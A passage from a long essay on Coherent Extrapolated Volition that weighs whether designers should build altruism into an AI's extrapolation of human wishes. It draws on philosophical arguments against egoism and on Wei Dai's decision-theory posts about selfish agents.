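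Designers could instead extend the base to every sentient being, including animals and artificial minds, in a sentientist version of CEV. Few people would accept a CEV that extrapolated only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the machine, even if they would probably be considerate after reflection. The argument for the sentientist version is that the same objection applies to a base made up only of humans. Those left out of the base have particular reason to worry, because people tend to care less about creatures unlike them, which can lead to practices such as factory farming.

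New minds would join the base when they came into existence. If the machine instead counted the wishes of minds it expected to create, it could score very well by creating billions that were easy to please. When minds join only once they exist, the existing members decide which ones to create, knowing that each will have a say. The wishes of Victor's servants would therefore count against his household from the moment he switched it on.

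Arbital says that we can trust human volitions to include animals if that is right, and that if they decide not to, including animals wasn't right. But in the theory of extrapolated volition, "right" refers to what the speaker's own volition would be. When Nora says that it is right to protect animals, she is talking about what she would want after reflection, so she can be correct even if a billion people like Victor would still disagree after extrapolation.

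The entry also acknowledges that the contributors could apply its warnings about permanent mistakes and strange animal wishes to the rest of humanity, and so extrapolate only themselves. Arbital proposes to address that danger by extrapolating everyone and letting the contributors check the result. But they could check a result that included animals in the same way. The entry then relies on the fact that animals don't sponsor the project and can't get angry about being left out.

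Arbital's final reason for leaving animals out is that they are powerless, which is also the main reason for building in some protection for them. The reason has some force for designers who need the consent of living people, since a machine that gave weight to all sentient beings might provoke enough opposition that nobody could build it. But this argument is about what people would let designers build, and it doesn't justify the result to the animals.

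### How much altruism, and whose

A designer who pushes Victor toward altruism has to say how far. Suppose his household gives him 10 points of welfare and takes 500 from the servants in total. He will give it up if he cares about their welfare more than 2 per cent as much as his own, since 2 per cent of 500 is 10. If the servants were merely bored and lost only 12 points, he would have to care about their welfare more than 83 per cent as much as his own to give it up. A little altruism is therefore enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

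A small weight on each person can still add up to an enormous one if Victor is supposed to care about enough people. If he gives every other mind 2 per cent of the weight he gives himself, a billion of them together count 20 million times as much as he does. He would have to give up everything he had if doing so made each of them even very slightly better off. A designer could limit the total weight, but would then have to decide how much of Victor's life should remain his own.

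Altruists may also disagree about what to do. Nora wants to free the servants, but another altruist might prefer to alter their minds so that they enjoyed the work. Both would end the suffering, and a designer who pushes Victor toward altruism has to choose between them or leave the choice to whatever Victor becomes. With a filter, the people who pass make that choice. The filter's designers still have to decide how much concern for others is enough to pass, but not what that concern should lead people to do.

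### Losing a vote

Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness, because he thinks it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He says that if the best people aren't good enough, the machine will have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

The post about Nobel Prize winners replies that disenfranchisement is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and that the chosen group might later decide to include everybody. Its author would not want al-Qaeda's programmers to choose their own wise men, but is confident that the laureates would be a better choice than humanity as a whole.

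Programmers' confidence that altruism is right doesn't justify building it in, since Al-Qaeda's programmers would be just as confident in their own choice. A better argument is that selfish people would still be protected if they had no vote. If Nora, who is altruistic, decides the future without Victor, who is selfish, she will still see that he has a home, enough to eat and something to enjoy, whereas Victor would have no reason to do the same for her if he decided it alone.

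But a filter gives Victor this protection only if the people who pass it are altruists. The man who repays kindness from conviction passes the 2010 filter, but Victor has shown him no kindness. If most of the remaining voters were like him, they could leave Victor with nothing. Arbital's fallback is safer for Victor, since the people left in it would care about others even if they had unchecked power. It is also fairer, because it applies only after the contributors have rejected a result in which he had a full vote.

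### Altruism that doesn't stop

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distrusts even his own extrapolated volition. In a LessWrong post called *Mahatma Armstrong*, he imagines it going wrong in seven stages.

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
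3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody can define sentience clearly, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
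6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be art in everything for the right beholder, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong says only that something like this could happen. He doesn't think Armstrong 7's values are any better for having grown out of his own, because he thinks torture could make him accept any values. If his later values conflicted badly with his present ones, he would want the present ones to take priority.

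Armstrong 1 wished to be better without any designer pushing him, so the story is a warning about faithful extrapolation as well as built-in altruism. An initial push toward altruism would add to the danger, because it could start changing people who had no wish to change. Filters don't push anybody, but they might fail to stop Armstrong 7, since he can take everyone's wish to live into account and still decide that the rocks matter more. The contributors' vote would be more likely to stop him.

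Some readers think Armstrong should have stopped himself. One points out that "value everything worthwhile" is circular, and that a more intelligent Armstrong ought to have noticed. Another distinguishes caring more about others from counting more things as "others". Someone who cares about others because he wants them to feel pleasure and avoid pain has a reason to include animals but not rocks. Designers could likewise build in a concern for beings that can suffer, instead of a general instruction to be more altruistic.

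The comments also propose rules for stopping. The simplest is to forbid the first bad step, but readers disagree about which one that is, with one picking the very first step and another the last. In one reader's imagined conversation, a young AI asks its programmer to identify the first forbidden step. He says he isn't clever enough and asks to be made a little cleverer. The AI then asks him for a rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

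A second suggestion is to simulate a debate between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, and to accept Armstrong 7's values only if Armstrong 1 is persuaded. Somebody objects that Armstrong 7 might use hypnosis or clever manipulation. The proposer would correct both sides on questions of fact and forbid any method that either would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. But deciding which facts matter morally is a large part of what the machine was supposed to work out.

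Another reader would have Armstrong 1 approve each new version before the machine went on to the next. A stricter rule would stop the machine from taking even the first step if the person's present self would object to where the later steps led. The reader who describes this rule acknowledges the drawback that a committed racist would never accept a version of himself who wasn't racist. He suggests instead limiting extrapolation to two or three steps and letting the person raise the limit later if his extrapolated self approves.

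One commenter compares Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man correctly sees where the argument leads, but he is wrong to count that against it. A rule that lets people reject a change because they dislike its consequences would protect Armstrong's life, but it would also have protected the man's prejudice.

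Requiring each version of a person to approve the next would also protect contented Victor, who will never agree to become kinder, though reluctant Victor may. A designer who adopts that rule can still leave contented Victor's volition out of the result, but cannot make that volition more generous.

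## Whether selfishness would survive ideal reflection

Designers who overrule Victor's selfishness must justify it, unless Victor would give it up himself if he thought clearly enough. Philosophers have argued for well over a century that egoism does not withstand clear thought. If they are right, and if extrapolation would lead Victor to see it, a faithful extrapolation of him would care about the servants, and designers would not need to build in altruism.

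Most of these arguments try to catch the egoist in an inconsistency. Whether they succeed depends on how much he has claimed.

### The egoist who claims very little

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, gave an argument of this kind and said where it stops working.

1. The egoist says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, as well as for him.
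2. From that point of view, his happiness matters no more than anyone else's equal happiness.
3. A reasonable person aims at what is good from that point of view.
4. Therefore the egoist should aim at everyone's happiness.

An egoist accepts the opening premise if he says, for example, that nature designed him to seek his own happiness. But a more careful egoist, such as Contented Victor, says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end. Sidgwick sees "no opening for any line of reasoning" that would lead this egoist to care about happiness in general. A utilitarian can still show him that kindness will often make him happier, but that only gives him a new means to the same end.

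In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore complains that Sidgwick never defines the phrases he uses to state egoism, such as "for him all-important". Moore argues that "my good" can only mean that my having something is good. If it is good, he says, everybody has a reason to promote it, so an egoist who denies this contradicts himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual reply, which is that "good for me" may be a separate idea from "good", or may mean what I ought to desire from my own point of view, and that neither meaning gives anyone else a reason to act.

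The argument is harder to dismiss when it is about pain. Victor's reason to stop his toothache seems to come from how it feels, and the fact that it is his seems to add nothing. A servant's pain may feel exactly the same, so Victor has the same reason to stop it. Victor's best answer is that he wants his own toothache to stop, has no similar desire about anyone else's, and never inferred a reason from the badness of pain in general.

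Others could also call Victor's selfishness arbitrary. If he cared only about people with blue eyes, they would ask why, and "I like blue eyes" would not satisfy them. Caring about only one person looks no less arbitrary. Sidgwick replies that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he does not see how anyone could prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. A utilitarian can agree that people are distinct and still ask why that should matter so much. This leaves Victor without a justification, but if he does not think he needs one, he can remain selfish without contradicting himself.

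Sidgwick was no happier about this than his critics. It seemed to him as certain as arithmetic that he should treat others as he thought they should treat him. He also thought it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. These two principles are consistent if God rewards virtue, but he found no intuition that assured him God does. Philosophers call the result the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick says that when duty and self-interest really conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops motivating anyone in either direction, so the stronger set of non-rational impulses determines what a person does.

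If he is right, perfect reasoning would not settle what an extrapolated person would do in the cases that matter most. Nora would act on her sympathy, and Victor on his wish for a clean house. Victor would have learned that generosity is reasonable too, but he had no interest in being generous.

### Tomorrow's pain and other people's

Sidgwick argued that if a utilitarian has to explain why anyone should give up his own happiness for another person's, an egoist should have to explain why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Later philosophers used this point against egoism.

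Thomas Nagel built *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) around this parallel, arguing first about prudence and then about altruism.

1. If Victor will have a reason to avoid pain next month, he has a reason to prepare for it now, even if he feels no present desire to. To deny this is to treat the present as the only real time.
2. Victor is one person among others who are equally real, just as the present is one time among others.
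3. Whatever he judges about his own reasons, he must be able to judge about the same man impersonally, without knowing that the man is himself, and the judgement must keep its power to motivate.
4. Judged impersonally, a reason to relieve Victor's pain is a reason for anybody to relieve it, and the same goes for the servants' pain.
5. Therefore, if Victor recognises only reasons to help himself, he is treating other people as less real than he is.

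Nagel calls this failure practical solipsism. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, explains that a practical solipsist accepts a justification for acting when he thinks "I" but loses it when he describes the same situation impersonally. Victor does not hold the ordinary solipsist's belief that no mind exists except his own.

Victor can answer that he loses nothing. He judges impersonally that every person has reason to look after himself. That includes each servant, whom he regards as perfectly real and as having excellent reasons to escape, but it doesn't give Victor a reason to unlock the door. Anyone who insists that an impersonal judgement must move whoever makes it to help is assuming that reasons are shared, which is what Nagel set out to prove.

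Nagel also appeals to resentment. If a stranger stands on Victor's foot, Victor will probably not only dislike it but also think that the stranger has a reason to move. But if Victor's pain gives a stranger a reason to act, a servant's pain gives Victor one too. This argument would embarrass many selfish people, who are indignant when others treat them as they treat others. A thoroughly consistent egoist would push the stranger off without thinking that the stranger had made a mistake.

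The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the book's argument in 1974, and Nagel gave it up. Thomas (2026) tries to revive it in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, a paper in an undergraduate journal. He imagines an impersonal being who knows every fact about everyone's experience, including that Victor experiences being Victor and Nora experiences being Nora. While it controls both their bodies, it has no reason to favour either. Then it jumps into one of their minds and finds that it is Victor. Thomas argues that it has learned nothing, because it already knew that Victor experiences being Victor, so it can have no new reason to put Victor first.

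Even if finding out that one is Victor adds no information, Victor's selfishness need not come from information. It may just be a desire that the impersonal being lacks. Thomas gives that being no values, and says it treats people equally because it has no reason to do otherwise. It therefore has no reason to help Nora or the servants either. Victor could accept all of the thought experiment's claims about knowledge and still have his selfish desires.

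### Why stop at one person?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit extends the comparison between times and people to argue against the self-interest theory, on which a rational person does whatever makes his own whole life go best.

1. The self-interest theory is neutral about time. A benefit counts equally whether it comes today or in thirty years.
2. It is partial about people. A benefit counts only if it comes to oneself.
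3. If a benefit should count equally whenever it comes because only its size matters, it should also count equally whoever gets it.
4. If a person may instead ignore a benefit because it is not his, it is unclear why he may not ignore it because it is not now.
5. Therefore the theory is an unstable compromise between caring about everyone at all times and caring only about what one wants at present.

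Parfit contrasts the self-interest theory with the present-aim theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor will want a good pension when he is old but does not care about it now. Under the self-interest theory he should save, but under the present-aim theory he should do what best satisfies his present desires, so he may spend the money.

An egoist can reply that a life has a unity that a collection of different people lacks, and that this justifies neutrality between times in one life but not between people. If the reply fails and Victor gives up his compromise, he can either become impartial or stop saving for his old age. The argument gives him no reason to choose one over the other, and the second choice would leave the servants no better off.

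Parfit also questions whether identity over time is worth caring about. Suppose surgeons move half of Victor's brain into one new body and half into another, and each of the resulting men has his memories, character and plans. It seems reasonable for Victor to care about both as he cares about himself. But they are two different men, so they cannot both be identical to him. Parfit concludes that psychological connections, such as memory and shared intentions, are what matter, and that identity matters only because it usually comes with them. These connections weaken over the years, so Victor may have little reason to be specially concerned about himself at ninety, and some reason to be specially concerned about anyone else who shares such connections with him now.

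Mark Johnston replied in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997) that people's concern for themselves never depended on a theory of what identity consists in. A case in which one man becomes two may give Victor a reason to extend that concern to both, but it does not show that he was wrong to care about himself as himself in ordinary life. Another reply is that a chain of overlapping connections may be enough. Victor at ninety remembers being seventy, and at seventy he remembered being fifty, so the chain reaches back to the present Victor even if the old man remembers nothing about him.

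Even without these replies, Parfit's conclusion would do little to help the servants. Suppose Victor comes to care about his self forty years from now only 30 per cent as much as he cares about his present self. He would still have no concern for the servants, and he might use the money he had been saving to buy more of them.

Parfit reported that when he stopped believing in a deep further fact about personal identity, he felt less cut off from other people and cared more about their lives. His argument does not imply this change, and someone else might accept the same conclusion and care less about everyone. Still, an argument may sometimes make people more altruistic without proving that they should be. This matters for extrapolation because it forecasts what people would come to want.

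### What Korsgaard takes from the egoist

Some people are selfish partly because they think self-interest is the rational default and generosity needs a special justification. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that self-interest is not the rational default. She uses "egoism" to mean the principle that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of his own desires and interests.

1. Reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but this leaves open what the ends should be.
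2. The egoistic principle names an end, the greatest overall satisfaction, and ranks it above any particular desire that conflicts with it.
3. It therefore goes beyond means-end reasoning and needs support of its own.
4. The support that egoists usually offer depends on a false picture of how people reason. What remains is the bare assertion that this kind of satisfaction is a person's good.
5. Therefore egoism is not the modest, scientific view of rationality that its defenders take it to be.

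People can really want things that don't make them happy, so it is a mistake to think that reasoning uncovers "real" desires only for what does. Korsgaard compares a woman who drinks white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, with an addict who takes heroin. The woman doesn't really want what is in the glass, but the addict, in the ordinary sense, obviously does want the heroin. Anyone who denies this is presenting a view about what the addict ought to want as a claim about his psychology.

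Someone who fears the drill more than next month's toothache will go to the dentist only if the thought that going is better for him overall can move him against his strongest desire. Egoism requires this sort of motivation, which hard-headed people tend to distrust. Korsgaard concludes that a prudent egoist must be able to act on a thought about what he has reason to do, just as a moral person must.

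She also struggles to find anything both rational and distinctively selfish in the idea of maximum satisfaction. It cannot just be the pursuit of desires that mention oneself, since a patriot wants *his own* country to be free and a man sick with remorse may want himself to suffer. Nor can it sensibly be the pursuit of satisfied feelings. She retells a story John Rawls used in his classes, in which the devil offers a choice to a man leaving for war. His family can flourish while he hears that they are miserable, or they can be miserable while he hears that they flourish, and he will forget having chosen. A man who wanted only to feel satisfied would choose misery for the family he loves. If the egoist instead weights each desire by how good a reason there is to satisfy it, he is just weighing up all his reasons, and some of them may concern other people. Weighting desires by intensity would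 give him a specifically egoistic principle, but he would then be adopting an eighteenth-century theory of happiness and could not claim to be neutral about what is good.

These arguments rebut the egoist's claim that reason requires selfishness, but they don't show that selfishness is irrational. Korsgaard says it does not follow that egoism is incoherent, and she calls its last line of defence "logically unassailable", adding that "All dogmatic positions are logically unassailable." She also says that if people had only self-directed desires, reason would require them to balance these desires against one another, so they would pursue their own good by default. This describes contented Victor, who never claimed that reason required him to be selfish.

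The lecture could change a different sort of man, one who suppresses his generous impulses because he thinks they are foolish. Once he sees that they were never irrational, he might act on them.

Elsewhere Korsgaard makes the more ambitious claim that nobody can fully govern his own actions unless he acts on principles he could will for everyone. If that is true, Victor's selfishness is a defect in his will. David Enoch replies in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that a person can ask why he should care about being an agent in that demanding sense, rather than something very similar that has no commitment to such principles. Victor might be content to be the latter.

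### Whether fully informed people would agree

Other philosophers ask what people would want under ideal conditions, much as CEV does. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on what he wants. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. He wanted the process to be free of values, so it may not rely on praise, prestige or moral language.

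Brandt expected benevolence to survive. He thought people acquire it early, as other people's distress becomes unpleasant to them, and that learning about its origin would not remove it. But a desire can pass his test whatever its content. He accepted that a desire would count as rational if childhood had fixed it so firmly that no facts could dislodge it. He also asked what moral code a fully rational but perfectly selfish person would support, which suggests he did not think full rationality excluded selfishness.

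Michael Smith expects more from reflection. His argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is roughly this:

1. What a person has reason to do is what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational.
2. When people argue about reasons, they assume that the answer is the same for anyone in the same circumstances.
3. Therefore, if there are any such reasons, all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.

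Smith's account of full rationality includes having all the relevant true beliefs and making one's desires as coherent and unified as possible. He admits that if people's desires would not converge under these conditions, there would be no reasons of this kind. He is hopeful that they would, because moral argument has already brought people closer to agreement, for example over slavery. He also discusses a successful criminal who, even after reflection, thinks he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms others. Smith accuses the criminal of intellectual arrogance for trusting his own judgement when almost everyone else who has thought about the question disagrees.

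David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting this agreement. People can make very different sets of desires coherent, so the demand for coherence is a weak reason to expect them to agree. Victor has one ultimate concern, so his desires seldom conflict. Nora is torn between her children, her work, strangers and animals. If the machine simplified each person's desires until none conflicted, it might change Nora much more than Victor.

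The history of slavery is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many people who changed their minds already cared about human beings but had believed false things about the enslaved. They resemble the mistaken Victor, who changes once he is better informed. Smith's charge of arrogance applies only to someone who makes a judgement that others dispute. The criminal does this when he says that he has a reason, but Victor can say what he wants without claiming to have a reason.

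Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the possibility of people who are fully informed, perfectly consistent and still appalling. She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. One is a Caligula whose only ultimate aim is to make others suffer. Another, borrowed from Parfit, is a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, although he minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Many philosophers think such people must be making a mistake, but Street thinks this impression fades once the example is filled in properly. A perfectly consistent Caligula would have no affection, shame or wish for company that conflicted with his cruelty. He would be more like an alien than a Roman emperor, and in her view nothing in his own values would make torture a mistake for him.

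Her point should also make designers cautious about contented Victor, a philosopher's invention. Real selfish people usually have a friend they would hate to lose or a memory they avoid. Greater coherence might give these more weight or discard them as noise.

### Being mistaken and finding out

The claim that egoism is a mistake is easily confused with the claim that an actual egoist, once extrapolated, would recognize the mistake and change what he wants. CEV would correct his egoism only if the second claim is true, because the machine acts on whatever the extrapolation returns.

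Egoism could be a mistake that Victor never recognizes. Even if Nagel was right that other people's pain gives everybody a reason to relieve it, the machine would still have to predict how Victor would respond to the proof. He might follow every step and remain unmoved, as Hume's sensible knave is by justice. More self-control would not help either, since it helps people do what they already think they should.

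Conversely, Victor could become kinder even if egoism was never a mistake. Parfit's report about himself is one example of how this might happen, and another might be Victor living for years among people he came to like. CEV would then produce a decent result, but its designers could not call the change a correction, and they would have to defend whatever influence caused it.

A designer might guarantee that an extrapolated Victor would care about the servants by defining clear thinking to include recognising other people's reasons. But this would build in altruism and call it rationality, because the designer would first have to know that egoism is a mistake and then tell the machine what recognising other people's reasons involves. If he defines clear thinking only by true beliefs, consistency and time to reflect, he can't know in advance whether Victor would care about the servants.

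Korsgaard gives another reason to distinguish prediction from justification. "Ought" can give advice, as in "you ought to see a dentist", or make a forecast, as in "he ought to be home by now". A machine that works out what Victor would want after fifty years of thought has made a forecast. Even if he would still want the servants, it doesn't follow that he should have them, and if he would free them, that doesn't prove he was wrong before.

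CEV requires less than most of these philosophers were trying to prove. Nagel and Smith wanted reasons that bind every rational being, whereas CEV requires only that enough people change, and they need not become impartial. In the earlier example, Victor gave up the household once he cared about the servants' welfare just over 2 per cent as much as his own. Reflection that moved most selfish people that far would protect the servants, even if it persuaded none of them that egoism was a mistake.

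The known arguments fail, but an extrapolated humanity might find a proof that Sidgwick missed, and Yudkowsky designed CEV to take advantage of one if it did. Still, contented Victor is hard to argue with because he claims so little, and greater intelligence would not require him to claim more. A designer who relies on reflection to make him less selfish is therefore making a prediction about human psychology.

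## What a selfish value refers to, and whether it is consistent

Even a claim as modest as Contented Victor's "I want what is good for me" contains words whose reference depends on the speaker. If Nora says it, she wants what is good for Nora. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals.

The indexical "me" makes selfishness awkward to transfer to a machine, for the same reason that the fully informed Victor-Plus might serve himself instead of Victor. If Victor copies his sentence into the machine word for word, the machine will look after itself. Somebody has to replace "me" with a description of Victor, which requires deciding what counts as Victor.

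People can be selfish without such a description. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, suggests in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) that a person's model of the world contains an object labelled SELF, and that he can be selfish by treating this object differently from the others. A machine whose model of the world contains only particles has no such object, so it would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. To be selfish on Victor's behalf, it would need a description of him.

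Dai compares the problem to a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its goal and its model of the world both include coins. When a prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people avoid this by keeping their everyday picture of the world and consulting physics only when it helps. He doubts that this will still work if people can have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

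One commenter on the post is unimpressed, saying that learning apples consist of atoms never made it harder to eat one. Another suggests a method of translation. Victor's brain already turns the world into a picture with a SELF in it, so a machine could trace that process to find which part of the world gets the label. This would work for the present Victor, but it would not pick out one man if somebody had copied him, because each copy would label himself SELF.

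### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how a programmer would build selfishness into an agent. He assumes that if people are selfish, evolution made them so, and he wants to know how their selfishness works. He considers three designs.

A perception-based agent ranks outcomes by what it will perceive. If Victor were like this, he would care about the pleasures and pains that reach him through his own nerves. He would not need a description of himself to pick them out, because nobody else's feelings reach him that way. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises the reward it receives through its inputs.

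A self-describing agent has a fixed goal about the state of the world. Its maker writes a detailed description of the agent into that goal at the start. Dai says people can't have begun this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

A narrowing agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Suppose eight people wake in dark rooms that seem identical, and Victor, one of them, cares equally about all eight. The lights come on and he sees a blue wall. Only four of the rooms are blue, so he now cares about four people. Then he hears a bell that rings in only two of the blue rooms, so he cares about two. Finally, he finds a scar on his hand that the other man who heard the bell does not have, and he now cares only about himself.

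Dai asks which of these agents are reflectively consistent, meaning that they would leave themselves as they are even if they could rewrite themselves. He says that the perception-based agent and the narrowing agent both fail this test because of a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov, describes a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells Victor that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks him for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it had predicted that he would pay after tails. Victor will never meet Omega again.

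Before the toss, the best thing for Victor is to be someone who will pay. He then has a half chance of gaining $10,000 and a half chance of losing $100:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If he is someone who will refuse, he gets nothing either way. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs him $100 and brings him nothing.

The perception-based Victor refuses because he has seen tails and will never perceive the $10,000. The narrowing Victor refuses because he does not care whether a Victor who made a different observation, by seeing heads, gets the money. Yet if either man had known about the deal before the toss, he would have bound himself to pay. Each therefore has a selfish reason to change the way he decides.

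Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this conflict. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, so it pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Dai models his self-describing agent on this theory. The agent's goal stays the same whatever it sees, so it still values what would have happened after heads.

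Not everyone thinks refusing is a mistake. According to LessWrong's reference page on counterfactual mugging, Nesov points out that the maxim "Rationalists should win" could be a reason to keep the money. A commenter on his post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If Victor were equally likely to meet either being, he would gain $2,475 on average by being willing to pay and $5,000 by being willing to refuse. So whether he should turn himself into someone who pays depends on which being he expects to meet.

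### Two copies and one choice

A reader of Dai's post asks whether counterfactual mugging, which seems to have no right answer, is the only objection to perception-based selfishness. The reply offers an example that needs no perfect predictor, in which a machine is about to copy Victor. Afterwards, one of the two men will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other.

| Policy | The man who chooses | The other man | What Victor expects before the copying |
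|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 for himself | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give 2 to the other | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Before the copying, Victor thinks he is equally likely to wake up as either man, so he hopes the one who chooses will give the 2 units away. But the man who chooses knows which one he is, and he takes the 1 unit because he would otherwise get nothing. A selfish Victor would therefore want to turn himself into some other kind of agent before he is copied.

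Victor might think that he will wake up only in the original body, and that the duplicate will be a stranger who resembles him. If a coin toss decides which man chooses, Victor still expects 0.5 if both men are selfish and 1 if both are altruistic. But he can now expect 1.5 if the original takes 1 when he chooses and the duplicate gives 2 when he does. He would then leave himself selfish and build altruism into his copy. The right policy for an egoist thus depends on which future people he counts as himself, the question that Parfit's divided-brain case raises.

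The man who chooses can say that nobody bound him to give anything away, and that he wants the 1 unit. He does not contradict himself, though he disagrees with what Victor wanted before the copying. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, calls such conflicts between a person's desires at different times dynamic inconsistency. It gives the example of someone who finds $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, but would much rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. Fifty-one weeks later, he will have no preference between those last two options, and a day later he will prefer the $100.

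People live with inconsistencies like this whenever they set an alarm at night and silence it in the morning, but a machine acting on Victor's volition would have to decide which Victor to obey. Even if it persuaded him to remove the inconsistency, he would only have to care about his own copies, so the two Victors could treat each other generously and share the household of servants.

### Freezing, rewinding or keeping the inconsistency

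If people's selfishness turned out to have this defect, Dai writes, they could freeze their present values, rewind them to an earlier state, or keep the inconsistency.

To freeze his values, Victor would write a permanent description of his present concerns and stop narrowing them. Dai says that an AI whose values narrowed in this way would freeze them on its own, because it would judge the narrowing by the values it already had. The result depends on when Victor freezes his values. If he does it before the copying, when he cares about both of the men he may become, the one who chooses will give away the 2 units. If he waits until afterwards, each man will be permanently selfish.

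People do not always judge themselves by their present values. Victor might decide that finding out which man he was should never have changed what he cared about. He could then undo the changes one at a time. After undoing the effect of the scar, he would care about two people. Undoing the effect of the bell would make it four, and undoing the effect of the blue wall would make it all eight. He would then have no special concern for himself, and if the servants were among the eight, he would want to free them.

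Victor could also keep the inconsistency because he doesn't want a way of deciding that feels too alien to him. Dai doesn't recommend any of the three.

Under CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", contented Victor would freeze his values. Rewinding them would make him share what he has with seven other people, and nothing he now cares about gives him a reason to want that. Reluctant Victor might welcome rewinding, since he already wishes he were less selfish. If the machine rewound contented Victor's values without his agreement, the designers would be building in altruism, even if they called it repairing an inconsistency.

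Rewinding also leads to impartial concern only because the narrowing agent started out caring about everyone, which Dai assumed "for concreteness." If it had started out caring only about humans, rewinding would make it care only about humans again, and the artificial servants would gain nothing. A perception-based agent has no wider concern to return to, because it has only ever cared about its own perceptions.

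A weaker assumption can produce the same result. If Victor starts out caring only about himself but thinks he is equally likely to be any of the eight people, he will choose as though he cared about them equally. In the same way, an egoist with an equal chance of being Dennis, one of his companions or their servant would ban the servants. But this reasoning protects Victor's servants only if they are among the eight.

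No real person begins life in either state. One commenter on Dai's post suggests that an infant first has to form the idea of a person, which applies to himself and to others. He then learns to care about himself and other people at different rates, depending on how readily he comes to feel what they feel. If this is right, Victor before he singled himself out was a baby who had no idea that there were people to care about, so rewinding him that far would not make him impartial.

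Another commenter asks whether people's values are selfish, or whether people act on an unspoken false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If Victor has such a belief, more knowledge might be enough to correct him. But the commenter suspects that nobody could settle the question from brain evidence without making a moral judgement. Someone could describe a paperclip-making AI as really wanting staples, but stuck with the belief that making the most paperclips also makes the most staples. A designer could similarly describe contented Victor as an altruist with a stuck belief, and then claim to be correcting a mistake.

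### Pointing at a particular person

Dai's puzzle begins with the fact that people are not born with descriptions of themselves. A commenter replies that they don't need them, because a person can point at himself. The commenter compares this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data in a file. If someone copies the number to another computer, it leads to different data, but if they move the whole computer, it still leads to the same data. Similarly, the word "me" in Victor's head refers to everything about him, although his brain contains no complete list of those things.

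Designers could use this method to have a machine act on Victor's selfish values by replacing "me" with "the man sitting in this chair". The machine would then look after Victor without being selfish itself. The same commenter notes that an agent can consistently care about one individual without being that individual. The method would also help with Victor-Plus, because his wish would still be about the man in the chair.

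The machine's goal should refer to what is actually good for Victor, though, not to its current estimate of it. Another commenter explains the difference by asking what an agent would do if it found out that its estimate was wrong. Suppose the machine believes that Victor loves opera, but he hates it. When it learns the truth, it will stop buying him tickets if its goal refers to what is good for him, but it will keep buying them if its goal is to satisfy the original estimate.

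Dai answers that he wants to explain why the particular individual a person cares about happens to be himself. Pointing to that individual does not explain this, but designers may not need the explanation if they only want to serve Victor.

They do need to decide what the pointer covers. If they point at Victor before the copying and include everyone he becomes, the machine's goal will be for the chooser to give away the 2 units, and the chooser will complain that it has stopped serving him. If each man gets his own pointer after the copying, the machine will help the chooser take the 1 unit, and the earlier Victor will not get what he wanted. Either pointer gives the machine a consistent goal, and neither includes the servants.

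## What experiments show about reflection and generosity

Experiments can test only small versions of the changes Yudkowsky's clauses describe. Researchers have given people, for example, a missing fact, a few more seconds to think, an argument for charity or a year with a mentor, and then measured how generous they were, usually with money.

### How selfish people are to begin with

The standard measure of generosity is the dictator game. A participant gets some money, say $10, and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say and can't reward or punish the participant, so an egoist should give nothing. Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred of these experiments in 2011 and found that participants gave away about 28 per cent on average, though few gave close to that amount. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally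 and 5 per cent gave it all away.

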